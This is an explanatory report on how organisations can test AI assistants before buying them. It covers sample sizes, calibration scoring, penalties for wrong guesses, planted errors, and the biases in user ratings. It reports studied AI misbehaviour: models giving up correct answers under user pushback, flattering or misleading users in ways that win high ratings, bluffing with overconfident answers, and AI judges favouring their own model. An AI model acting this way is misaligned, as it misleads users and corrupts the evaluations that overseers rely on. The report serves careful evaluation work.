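AI graders are cheaper than people, but they need checking too. Tan and colleagues cite research in which AI graders accepted most correct answers but failed to reject many wrong ones, a weakness satisfied users share. Their tool counts an AI grader's scores only if the grader agrees well enough with human markers on a sample. The default threshold is low, about what random guessing would score on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

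### How many questions?

Suppose the organisation wants to tell System A, which gets 10% of its answers wrong, from System B, which gets 16% wrong. If each system answers a separate set of independent questions, the number needed per system is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.16 \times 0.84\right]}{(0.16 - 0.10)^2} \approx 490.$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a difference of this size four times out of five. With only 200 answers per system, A came out ahead 96% of the time in the earlier calculation, but its lead would be statistically significant less than half the time, so the organisation often couldn't rule out luck.

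Giving both systems the same questions usually reduces the number needed. The comparison depends only on questions where one system fails and the other doesn't, and both tend to fail on hard questions. Suppose both systems fail on 7% of questions, A alone fails on 3% and B alone on 9%. Their error rates are still 10% and 16%, but about 260 shared questions now give the same power. If the two systems' errors were unrelated, sharing questions wouldn't reduce the sample size, but it would still avoid the work of writing a second set. The standard method for this comparison is McNemar's test, which Ali and colleagues also recommend.

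Answers to questions about the same document are not fully independent, because an assistant that misreads a contract may get every question about it wrong. If results within a document have a correlation of 0.1, 490 questions spread over 49 documents provide about as much information as 258 independent ones. It is better to ask a few questions about each of many documents.

Repeating a question tests consistency, but it doesn't create a new question. Ali and colleagues cite a benchmark on which AI agents that completed 60% of tasks on a single attempt might complete only 25% of them on all eight attempts. If every attempt had been an independent draw with a 60% chance of success, the agents would have completed fewer than 2% of the tasks all eight times. Some tasks must therefore have been reliably easy and others reliably hard. Ali and colleagues suggest running each task at least twice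 for a drafting assistant and at least four times for one that uses tools.

### Arguing with the assistant

An accuracy test made of neutral questions will miss most sycophancy, because the user gives no opinion for the assistant to agree with. Paired prompts ask the same question with and without a user's opinion. Suppose a supplier's contract requires 60 days' notice. One version of the prompt just asks for the notice period, another adds "I think it's 60 days" and a third adds "I think it's 30 days". If accuracy is 90% on the plain version and 75% when the user suggests a wrong answer, the suggestion has lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. Where there is no right answer, as with feedback on a draft, the user can claim to love the draft in one version and dislike it in the other. Blind markers then check whether the assistant's verdict changed.

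In a challenge test, the tester challenges the assistant after it has answered. The tester might ask "Are you sure?", insist on a wrong answer, or, if the assistant was wrong, quote the clause that proves it. In some conversations, the tester should only ask the assistant to repeat its answer, because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason.

The type of challenge greatly affects how often models change their answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, and making an explicit false claim changed 15% to 34%.

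A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how it will react to a false claim. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models on questions about images, and their initial accuracy ranged from 41% to 69%. Their tendency to give in to a false claim varied far more, from 6 to 73 percentage points after subtracting the answer changes that occurred without one.

Testers should count harmful reversals, where the assistant abandons a correct answer, separately from justified corrections, because the usual "flip rate" mixes the two. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

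| | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant C | 80 | 8 | 12 | 84 |
| Assistant D | 80 | 16 | 4 | 68 |

Both assistants changed 20 answers, but C became more accurate over the conversation and D became much less accurate. Real models also differ in which answers they change. In *Geometric Parrots*, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false claims least often, but it also accepted corrections least often. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely and accepted many more corrections. A test that only challenged right answers would have ranked Gemini first, even though it may simply resist changing any answer.

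In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir (2026) found that pushback made two small models abandon about 42% of their right answers but correct only about 13% of their wrong ones. Aamir also found that searching the replies for particular strings of text missed many cases where the models gave in, and understated the rate by 18 to 24 points. A person, or an AI grader checked against people, should read the replies.

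Small changes in wording can affect results as much as the differences testers are trying to measure. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined the sycophancy benchmark SycEval. Its creators had reported that models give in more often when users object before the model answers than when they object afterwards. But in the mildest objections, only the early version named a specific wrong answer. When Gupta and colleagues made both versions name one, the result reversed in three of five comparisons. By itself, naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 50 points.

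They also found that moving an instruction about the reply's format from the objection to the original question made one model cave more and another cave less. They tested only small open models, so the size of these effects may not carry over to commercial products. Testers can easily avoid the problem by reading each pair of prompts side by side and making sure the prompts differ only in what they are meant to test.

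Testers should also let the assistant reply at its normal length. They often demand one-word answers because these are easy to mark, but *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models have space to reason, they mostly correct themselves more than they cave in response to an uninformative challenge. Models cut off before they finish reasoning tend either to resist both pressure and correction or to accept both. In the same work, telling one small model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, so a buyer who adds such an instruction should test whether it works.

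A pilot should run each challenge several times. Gupta and colleagues, who ran each prompt 20 times, point out that if a model gives in to pressure 20% of the time, its most likely reply will still be to keep its answer, so a tester who records only that reply will conclude that the model never gives in.

### Why not use a public sycophancy ranking?

Public benchmarks save a pilot less work than they could because they disagree with one another. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. SycEval measures whether a model gives up factual answers when challenged. ELEPHANT uses open-ended requests for advice and measures whether a model validates users, avoids being direct with them and accepts their framing. A finance team checking figures could therefore reasonably choose a different assistant from a manager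 seeking advice about a difficult colleague.

Even benchmarks on similar subjects can give different results. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested ten models on real-world interpersonal conflicts and found Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most sycophantic. ELEPHANT also covers social situations, but it tested an older Gemini. The two benchmarks also use different marking criteria, so the change of version may not fully explain the difference in results.

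Test results apply to a particular version of a model, and vendors often replace versions within months. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Gemini and found a pattern in their sycophancy scores that held in all 1,000 resamplings of the data. However, the people who rated some of the replies agreed only moderately about which were sycophantic. Last year's ranking may therefore describe a different model from the one a buyer is considering, judged by a standard that the buyer's own staff wouldn't share.

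A public ranking can still suggest which behaviours to test. The organisation then has to write the paired prompts around its own work and run them on the exact version it plans to buy, with the same system prompt and settings.

### Scoring stated confidence

To measure calibration, testers ask the assistant to give a percentage with each answer, then compare those percentages with the results. The simplest summary is the Brier score:

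$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability that answer $i$ is right, and $o_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A wrong answer given at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, while one given at 55% adds 0.30. An assistant gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right, so bluffing doesn't pay.

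The three systems described near the beginning each got 70 of 100 answers right. The one that always reported 90% confidence scores 0.25, and the one that always reported 70% scores 0.21. The one that reported higher confidence in its stronger answers than in its weaker ones scores 0.17.

A reliability table shows where the confidence goes wrong. Here is one for an invented assistant that gave 200 answers and got 148 right:

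| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 95% | 100 | 84 | 84% |

The assistant's average confidence is 83.5% and its accuracy is 74%, so it is overconfident by 9.5 points. The gap in the top row could easily be bad luck, since 40 answers are too few to tell 55% from 60%. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the bottom row, because an assistant that was right 95% of the time would almost never make 16 errors in 100 answers. These errors are also the most dangerous, since a user who trusts the percentages would check those answers last.

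The assistant's Brier score is 0.189. It would have scored 0.192 by claiming 74% confidence in every answer, so varying its confidence barely improved the score. This baseline comparison is useful because the Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a more accurate assistant can score better than a rival even if it is worse calibrated.

Real assistants give a wider spread of percentages, so testers have to group them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses ten equal bands and a fixed rule for converting verbal expressions of confidence into numbers. Setting the rule in advance stops anyone from deciding after seeing the results that "probably" meant 60%.

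An assistant could be well calibrated when asked for a percentage but sound equally certain of everything in ordinary prose, which is all that staff will normally see. Testers can check for this by showing ordinary answers to people who don't know the subject, asking them how likely each answer is to be right, and putting those estimates into the same table.

### Penalising wrong guesses

Plain accuracy gives no credit for declining to answer, so an assistant that guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, proposes a scoring rule with a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an assistant has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns it an average of

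$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

Suppose one assistant answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Another gets 74 right and 6 wrong, and declines the other 20. The first has the higher plain accuracy, 80% to 74%. But if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the first scores $80 - 60 = 20$ and the second scores $74 - 18 = 56$. The second scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.43 points.

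An organisation can set the penalty by comparing the harm a wrong answer does with the benefit a right one brings. In the earlier example, a right answer saved 10 minutes and a wrong one wasted 30, so the penalty would be 3. It might be close to zero for drafting an informal email, and it should be very high for a drug dose. If the organisation can't agree on a figure, it can calculate the scores for several penalties and see whether the highest-scoring system changes.

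The reversal also occurs with real models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

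In one test, a safeguard made a model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. It cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a buyer looking only at accuracy would have switched it off. But when each wrong answer lost a point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

Kalai and colleagues recommend telling the model how the test will score its answers. When they did this with four leading models of late 2025, the models declined more questions as the penalty for wrong answers rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. Newer models may do better, but a buyer can't know without testing them.

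An assistant may decline often without weighing the risk. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with a threshold of 0.75. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. Moon recommends reporting how often a model declines, whether that changes with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

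Applying the penalty without telling the assistant makes more sense for a workplace pilot, since staff won't state a scoring rule when they ask a question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this with products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8, and includes questions that the documents cannot answer. This tests each product's normal behaviour rather than its ability to follow exam instructions.

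### Planting errors for staff to find

The tests so far measure only the assistant. An organisation also needs to know whether its staff exercise appropriate reliance, accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Organisers can put known errors into some of the outputs that staff review and record how often staff accept them. They should also record how often staff accept outputs known to be correct, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

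*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disputed 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. Disputing a rating made little difference to what they did next. They revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. A pilot should therefore record both whether staff say something looks wrong and what they finally send or sign.

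The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real mistakes. For financial figures, *Counting the Bandages* used numbers from the wrong period or the wrong company, and numbers with two digits swapped. Organisers should also plant omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes an experiment with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were all omissions, where the experimenter had deleted information. The reviewers in both experiments were AI systems, but people probably find omissions hard to notice too.

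When a pilot compares two assistants, organisers can plant the same errors in outputs written in each assistant's usual style. This is the most direct way to test whether a confident manner hides mistakes, as it did for the confident version of System B. Distinguishing a 25% detection rate from a 15% rate would require about 250 planted errors per assistant, or five for each of 50 reviewers, and somewhat more if some reviewers are much more careful than others.

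Planting errors too often can make reviewers more careful than usual. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more when its instructions gave a higher error rate, and staff who keep finding mistakes will probably become more careful too. Keeping planted errors as rare as real ones avoids this, but at a rate of 10%, 250 errors require 2,500 reviewed outputs. Most organisations will have to accept a higher rate of planted errors and treat the detection rate they measure as optimistic.

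Planting errors also means deceiving staff, at least briefly. Organisers can tell everyone beforehand that the trial will include some test items, without identifying them, and plant the errors in copies of finished work so that no false figure reaches a customer. They should also promise not to use the results to assess individuals, or staff will check far more carefully than usual. Afterwards, they should show each person which items contained errors and what the right answers were.

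Few organisations seem to have measured what share of errors their reviewers catch. Ali and colleagues made this catch rate part of their system but had not yet measured it in the bank. They predict that reviewers will catch fewer than 70% of the errors in fluent drafts with citations, and that the share will fall as assistants improve and reviewers see fewer errors.

### Demonstrations and fuller tests

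In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026), an independent researcher, measured how often a fuller test changes the verdict of a simple demonstration. Four models did six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms and reconciling accounts. They repeated each task three times in each of three set-ups, which gave 72 combinations of task, model and set-up.

To pass the demonstration, a combination had to get everything right on one case in one run. To pass the fuller test, it had to meet four standards:

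- at least 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats
- the same output each time it received the same input
- at least 95% of its quoted sources really present in the documents
- stated confidence that was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration and 32 passed the fuller test. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration, 22 missed the accuracy standard in the fuller test. The other three failed only because their output varied between runs, which a single demonstration cannot reveal. One model scored 93% across all the tasks but got only 32% of the reconciliation answers right. It could give a plausible yes or no on whether the accounts balanced, but only about half of those answers were right, and it rarely found the correct discrepancy.

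Ahuja also estimated the review burden, the share of output a person must check to leave no more than 1% of items wrong. The reviewer starts with the items the assistant is least confident about and stops at a cut-off. Ahuja chose the cut-off using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Set-up | Share to review | Kept errors within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Gives sources and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
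| Also checks its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The 100% figure follows from the method, since a reviewer cannot rank answers by confidence if the assistant states none. But the models extracted fund terms perfectly in every set-up, and a firm that knew this could sensibly check only a sample. The 44% is probably too low, because Ahuja calculated with hindsight that reviewers of the self-checking set-up would have needed to check at least 47%. Some of the cut-offs must therefore have let too many errors through. The middle row is the most useful for a buyer. Asking for sources and confidence roughly halved the checking but did not make the answers more accurate, and in 3 of 20 cases it left more errors than the firm would accept.

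Ahuja chose the standards, and a lower accuracy requirement would have let more combinations pass. Four of the six tasks used computer-generated documents, which are tidier than real ones. The experiment had no users, so nobody knows whether staff would have liked the combinations that failed.

Ahuja generated most of the documents from a list of answers so that the answer key would be reliable, but one entry was still wrong. It classified a client as meeting the legal size tests for a professional investor when the client's figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. The automatic checks all missed the error, and Ahuja found it only after noticing an implausible result. An organisation that writes its key by hand will probably make more such mistakes, so someone should recheck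 every question on which several assistants give the same answer and it differs from the key.

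## How should user ratings be collected and weighed?

User ratings are more informative when staff give them after learning whether an answer was right, and when the organisation assigns staff to systems at random. But no method of collecting ratings can capture errors that nobody has found, and statistical analysis cannot recover them afterwards. An organisation should therefore set minimum standards for accuracy, resistance to pressure and calibration, and use satisfaction ratings only to choose among the systems that meet them.

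### Rating after the truth is known

People who rate an answer without knowing whether it is right may reward agreement both because it is pleasant and because it makes the answer look more likely to be correct. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) registered an experiment in May 2026 that could separate these reasons. They planned to have 800 American adults answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI's answers to 30 of them, estimate how likely each was to be right, and rate it from 0 to 5 stars. Half the participants would learn the correct answers before rating and half afterwards. Half would get questions on mathematics and English usage, and half on political and social facts that people often get wrong.

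The experiment also varies how often the AI agrees with people who are wrong. It repeats their mistake 45% of the time in one group and 25% in the other, but gives the right answer almost equally often (44% and 47%). Each answer uses one of ten prepared templates, so tone does not vary with agreement or correctness.

The most useful comparison is between wrong answers that repeat the participant's own mistake and wrong answers that make a different one. People who rate the shared mistake higher before learning the truth may believe it. If they still rate it higher afterwards, they are rewarding agreement itself, or perhaps forgiving an error they made too. Unlike the experiments described earlier, this would directly measure how much agreement raises ratings on factual questions. A brief search found no published results, so for now it is only a design. A pilot could easily copy the timing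 by showing staff some of the marked test answers, each beside the correct answer, before asking for ratings.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the timing of ratings matters. They trained one version of a small shopping assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome of the purchase. An AI model generated the ratings during training. They then tested both versions on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated it. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

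| Assistant trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A survey at the end of the conversation would have shown a tie between the two assistants, since their ratings differed by only 0.05 points, which is well within chance. Once people knew the outcome, the gap was more than a point. Utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Immediate ratings correlated with utility for the assistant trained on outcomes, but showed no significant correlation for the assistant that misled people.

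The purchases were fictional and participants learned the outcome within minutes, whereas users at work may never learn it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that an automated classifier flagged as likely to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the AI's guidance and often regretted it, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief, apparently because they hadn't noticed. A later survey can pick up only the harm that users have discovered by then.

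### Who tries which system

Organisations often have fewer licences than interested staff, which makes a lottery easy to justify. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), 56 firms randomly allocated some of their licences among more than 6,000 workers, and most kept to the allocation for the full six months. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a firm with 50 licences to allocate needed at least 100 workers in the draw. Two firms agreed to take part but never randomised. Most firms also kept their highest-priority workers out of the draw, since everyone who entered had only an even chance of a licence.

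Even after people have signed up for a trial, letting them choose their tasks can distort the comparison between those with and without AI. In the Central Bank of Ireland trial described in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), organisers mostly gave participants the task they preferred because they feared people would otherwise drop out. The data task attracted technical staff, which may explain why people without AI did so well on it. The organisers said they would randomise tasks in future.

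A lottery among volunteers makes the groups comparable, but volunteers may not represent the eventual users. Reweighting their ratings can partly correct for this. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) estimates how different demographic groups rate each model and then weights the groups by their share of the population. An organisation could do the same with job roles. Suppose people who draft emails rate an assistant 85 and lawyers rate it 60. If nine in ten raters draft emails, the average is 82.5. If lawyers will make up half of the eventual users, the reweighted average is 72.5. Reweighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as enthusiasm for AI.

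Colleagues also share tools and tips. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about people in the comparison group using AI without permission, effects that spread within a team, and product updates partway through the trial. Its remedies include randomising whole teams where members influence one another and keeping the same model version throughout.

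In a crossover trial, every participant uses both systems, one after the other, and half start with each, so each person serves as their own comparison. If half of the variation in ratings comes from some people rating more generously than others, a crossover needs only about a quarter as many people as a trial in which each person uses one system. Like adding raters, this design reduces noise but not bias. It also has the drawback of carry-over, since someone who has learned to write good prompts on the first system may get more out of the second. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the ratings from the first period alone.

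Where possible, staff should use both systems through the same plain interface, under neutral names, though they may still recognise a product's style. Evidence on AI judges suggests that hiding names can do little to reduce bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges of medical answers favoured their own model's answers even when they could not see who had written them. Revealing the names reduced this bias by only about 8%. People may behave differently, but it is sensible to remove distinctive formatting too.

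### What to ask, and whom

A single rating mixes several judgements. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians asked their own medical questions and chose between answers from two randomly selected models. They gave a reason for 153 of their 1,571 choices. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy.

Pilots should ask separately whether users liked an answer, whether it was useful and whether it was correct. The sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' work was popular mainly for making people feel understood, and separate questions would reveal that appeal. They are less likely to make users' ratings of correctness more accurate. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately made AI judges significantly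 better at assessing facts but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' assessments.

Asking users what they did with an answer is more useful than asking whether they liked it. "Did you check this answer, against what, and what did you change?" produces a record that an evaluator can verify. An answer that three people liked and nobody checked should not count as three votes for its accuracy. A follow-up some weeks later should repeat these questions and ask whether anything has since turned out to be wrong.

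People who receive AI-assisted work can also rate it. In the field experiment in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), 11 teaching assistants could use AI drafts when writing homework feedback, and surveys asked the 88 participating students how useful the feedback was. Recipients have never chatted with the assistant, so its flattery of the user cannot sway them. They may still be biased, since students can also enjoy undeserved praise.

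### Adjusting ratings for length, tone and agreement

An analyst can try to remove the influence of style after the votes are in. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this for length and formatting. When users choose between answers from systems A and B, the method models the vote as

$$P(\text{B preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_B - \beta_A + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

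Here $\beta$ is a system's appeal apart from the measured features of style, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. With every $\Delta_f$ set to zero, the formula predicts the vote between answers that match on those features. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses the same idea to estimate what an AI judge would prefer if both answers were equally long.

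The result depends heavily on $\gamma_f$. Suppose B wins 60% of votes and its answers are always one unit longer than A's on the model's length scale. *RSI Arena* (2026) estimated $\gamma_f$ for length at 0.17 from one set of votes and 0.39 from another. Adjusting for length would reduce B's share to 56% with the first estimate and 50% with the second. A small pilot could not estimate the coefficient precisely enough to choose between those conclusions.

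Analysts can adjust for tone in the same way. Arena, which publishes the Chatbot Arena rankings, had an AI model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and also counted emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena acknowledges that better answers may also tend to have a more positive tone, in which case the adjustment would remove some of the effect of quality too.

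*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare unnamed models. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, including one that fell 48 places and another that rose 43. But there was no sign that the adjusted rankings measured ability better. The ranking adjusted only for formatting agreed slightly less than the raw ranking with each of the seven independent capability tests, though the differences could be due to chance. Adjusting AlpacaEval for length did raise its correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but Chatbot Arena is itself a ranking by votes.

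Bold headings may win votes regardless of what is under them, or better models may organise their answers better, and the votes fit both explanations equally well. If an assistant writes longer summaries because it found more of the relevant clauses, adjusting for length penalises it for being more thorough. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and running experiments that vary the presentation of identical content. If a pilot has only two systems, and B always uses headings while A never does, analysts cannot work out from the votes whether staff prefer B or prefer headings. Putting a sample of both systems' answers into the same template before anyone rates them is more reliable than adjusting the votes afterwards.

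A high correlation between raw and adjusted ratings is only partly reassuring, because a buyer usually wants only the top model, and adjustment can change which model that is. In MedArena, the correlation was 0.96, but the top model still fell to third after adjustment.

Agreement is harder to adjust for than length, because an accurate assistant should agree with users who are right. Suppose users state an opinion in 100 questions and are right in 80. An assistant that is always right agrees 80 times. A worse assistant that corrects all the mistaken users but also wrongly contradicts 15 of the correct ones agrees 65 times. Deducting points for agreement would penalise the better assistant more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader avoids this problem by checking whether each claim is valid. They also found that the preference for agreement was stronger among users who signalled little openness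 to disagreement, so one fixed deduction would not suit everyone. To adjust for unwarranted agreement, the people running a pilot therefore have to know when users were wrong, and if they know that, they can measure accuracy directly.

### Weighted sums and minimum thresholds

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a chosen weight and adds the results. In the original example, A scored 90 for accuracy and 97.5 for satisfaction, while the agreeable B scored 84 and 99. If satisfaction and accuracy are the only criteria, B wins only when satisfaction carries more than 80% of the weight. Ordinary weights would therefore correct the mistake, provided someone had measured accuracy.

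They might not if the satisfaction gap were larger. If it were 16 points, as it was between Naveed and Fain's objective and default chatbots, B would win whenever satisfaction carried more than about 27% of the weight. The table below applies both decision rules to this case, with invented figures for satisfaction, pressure and calibration. The calibration score is 100 minus the system's overconfidence in points.

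| Measure | Weight | Minimum | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 40% | None | 80 | 96 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 88 | 90 | 84 |
| Right answers kept when challenged | 20% | 90 | 95 | 80 |
| Calibration | 10% | 95 | 96 | 91 |
| Weighted sum | | | 87.6 | 88.7 |

B has the higher weighted sum, although it is worse than A on everything except satisfaction. With minimum thresholds instead, A passes all three tests and B fails all three, so the organisation never compares their satisfaction scores.

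The weights used in practice can make an important criterion almost irrelevant, as Ontario's did with accuracy. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) scored answers about Microsoft's Entra, which controls who can log in to an organisation's software. Safety and the ability to undo a change counted for 5% of the marks, so an answer with no plan for undoing a mistake could still have scored 95%. Rescaling the scores can have a similar effect. If the best system on each measure gets 100 and the worst gets 0, B's original lead of 1.5 points in satisfaction counts for as much as A's lead of 6 points in accuracy.

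Thresholds can also fail if they are too low. If the minimums were 80 for accuracy, 75 for pressure and 90 for calibration, both systems would pass and B would win on satisfaction. With the original ratings of 97.5 and 99, B would still win under these thresholds, while A would win by almost 5 points under the weighted sum. Managers should therefore base the minimums on what the work requires, for example by having staff answer the same test questions without AI. If staff get 88% right, an assistant that scores 84% would probably need careful supervision to avoid making the service worse. When two systems pass with similar satisfaction scores, managers should choose the more accurate one.

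The other difficulty is that a system near the minimum score can pass or fail by chance. On a test of 260 questions with a minimum of 88%, A would fail about 13% of the time and B would pass about 4% of the time. A near miss is a reason to mark more questions rather than round the score up. If no system passes, the organisation should buy none of them, which a ranking by total score does not allow for.

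### A pilot plan with costs

Suppose a housing association is choosing between two AI assistants for 400 staff who answer tenants' questions about repairs, rent and tenancy rules. Licences cost £25 per person per month and an hour of staff time costs £30. All the figures here are assumed, but they give an idea of the scale.

Only the project team uses the two systems in the first three weeks. The team writes 260 questions from closed cases, and two markers score both systems' answers blind. The team also challenges 100 of each system's answers, three times each, and checks calibration using the confidence stated with each of the 260 answers. The minimums are in the table above. Testing first saves money because a system that fails never reaches the staff. If the candidates were A and B, the rest of the pilot would only need to find out whether people would use A.

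If both systems pass, 40 staff chosen by lottery use each one for three weeks, under the names Blue and Green. Half start with Blue and half with Green. Each week they rate a few answers after looking up how the case turned out. Two weeks after the trial ends, they answer the questions about liking, usefulness and checking. Tenants who received a reply say whether it settled the matter. If the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale, 40 people are enough to detect an average difference of about 0.45 points.

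| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing and rechecking 260 questions | 80 |
| Marking 520 answers twice and settling disagreements | 60 |
| Reading 600 replies to challenges | 20 |
| Training and ratings, 2 hours for each of 40 staff | 80 |
| Follow-up survey and tenants' ratings | 20 |
| Set-up and analysis | 40 |
| Total | 300 |

The staff time costs £9,000, and two months of licences for 40 people cost £2,000. The £11,000 total is about 9% of the £120,000 annual cost of licences for all 400 staff. Most of the testing cost does not depend on the number of users, so the plan is relatively expensive for a small organisation.

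A charity with 15 staff should first drop the recipients' ratings and any statistical adjustment, then the crossover, since so few people cannot produce a reliable ranking. Talking with each staff member about what went wrong would be more useful. The charity should keep the answer key and the challenges, even if it can manage only 50 questions. If the pass mark is 88% correct, a system that gets 30% of answers wrong would pass less than 1% of the time. But B would pass about 29% of the time and A would fail about 23% of the time, so a test this small can rule out a bad system but cannot show which of two fairly good ones is better.

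After the purchase, the housing association should keep the questions private and rerun them whenever the vendor announces a new model, and every few months in case the vendor changes the model without notice. Markers need to read only the answers whose substance has changed. Suppose the new version gets 20 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 6 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 5.4 points, and a split that uneven would arise by chance about 1% of the time. If the assistant remembers its users, the association should also repeat the challenges from a few accounts in regular use, because a fresh account may not show how agreeable the assistant has become. The association can delay a new satisfaction survey until the updated version has passed these tests.
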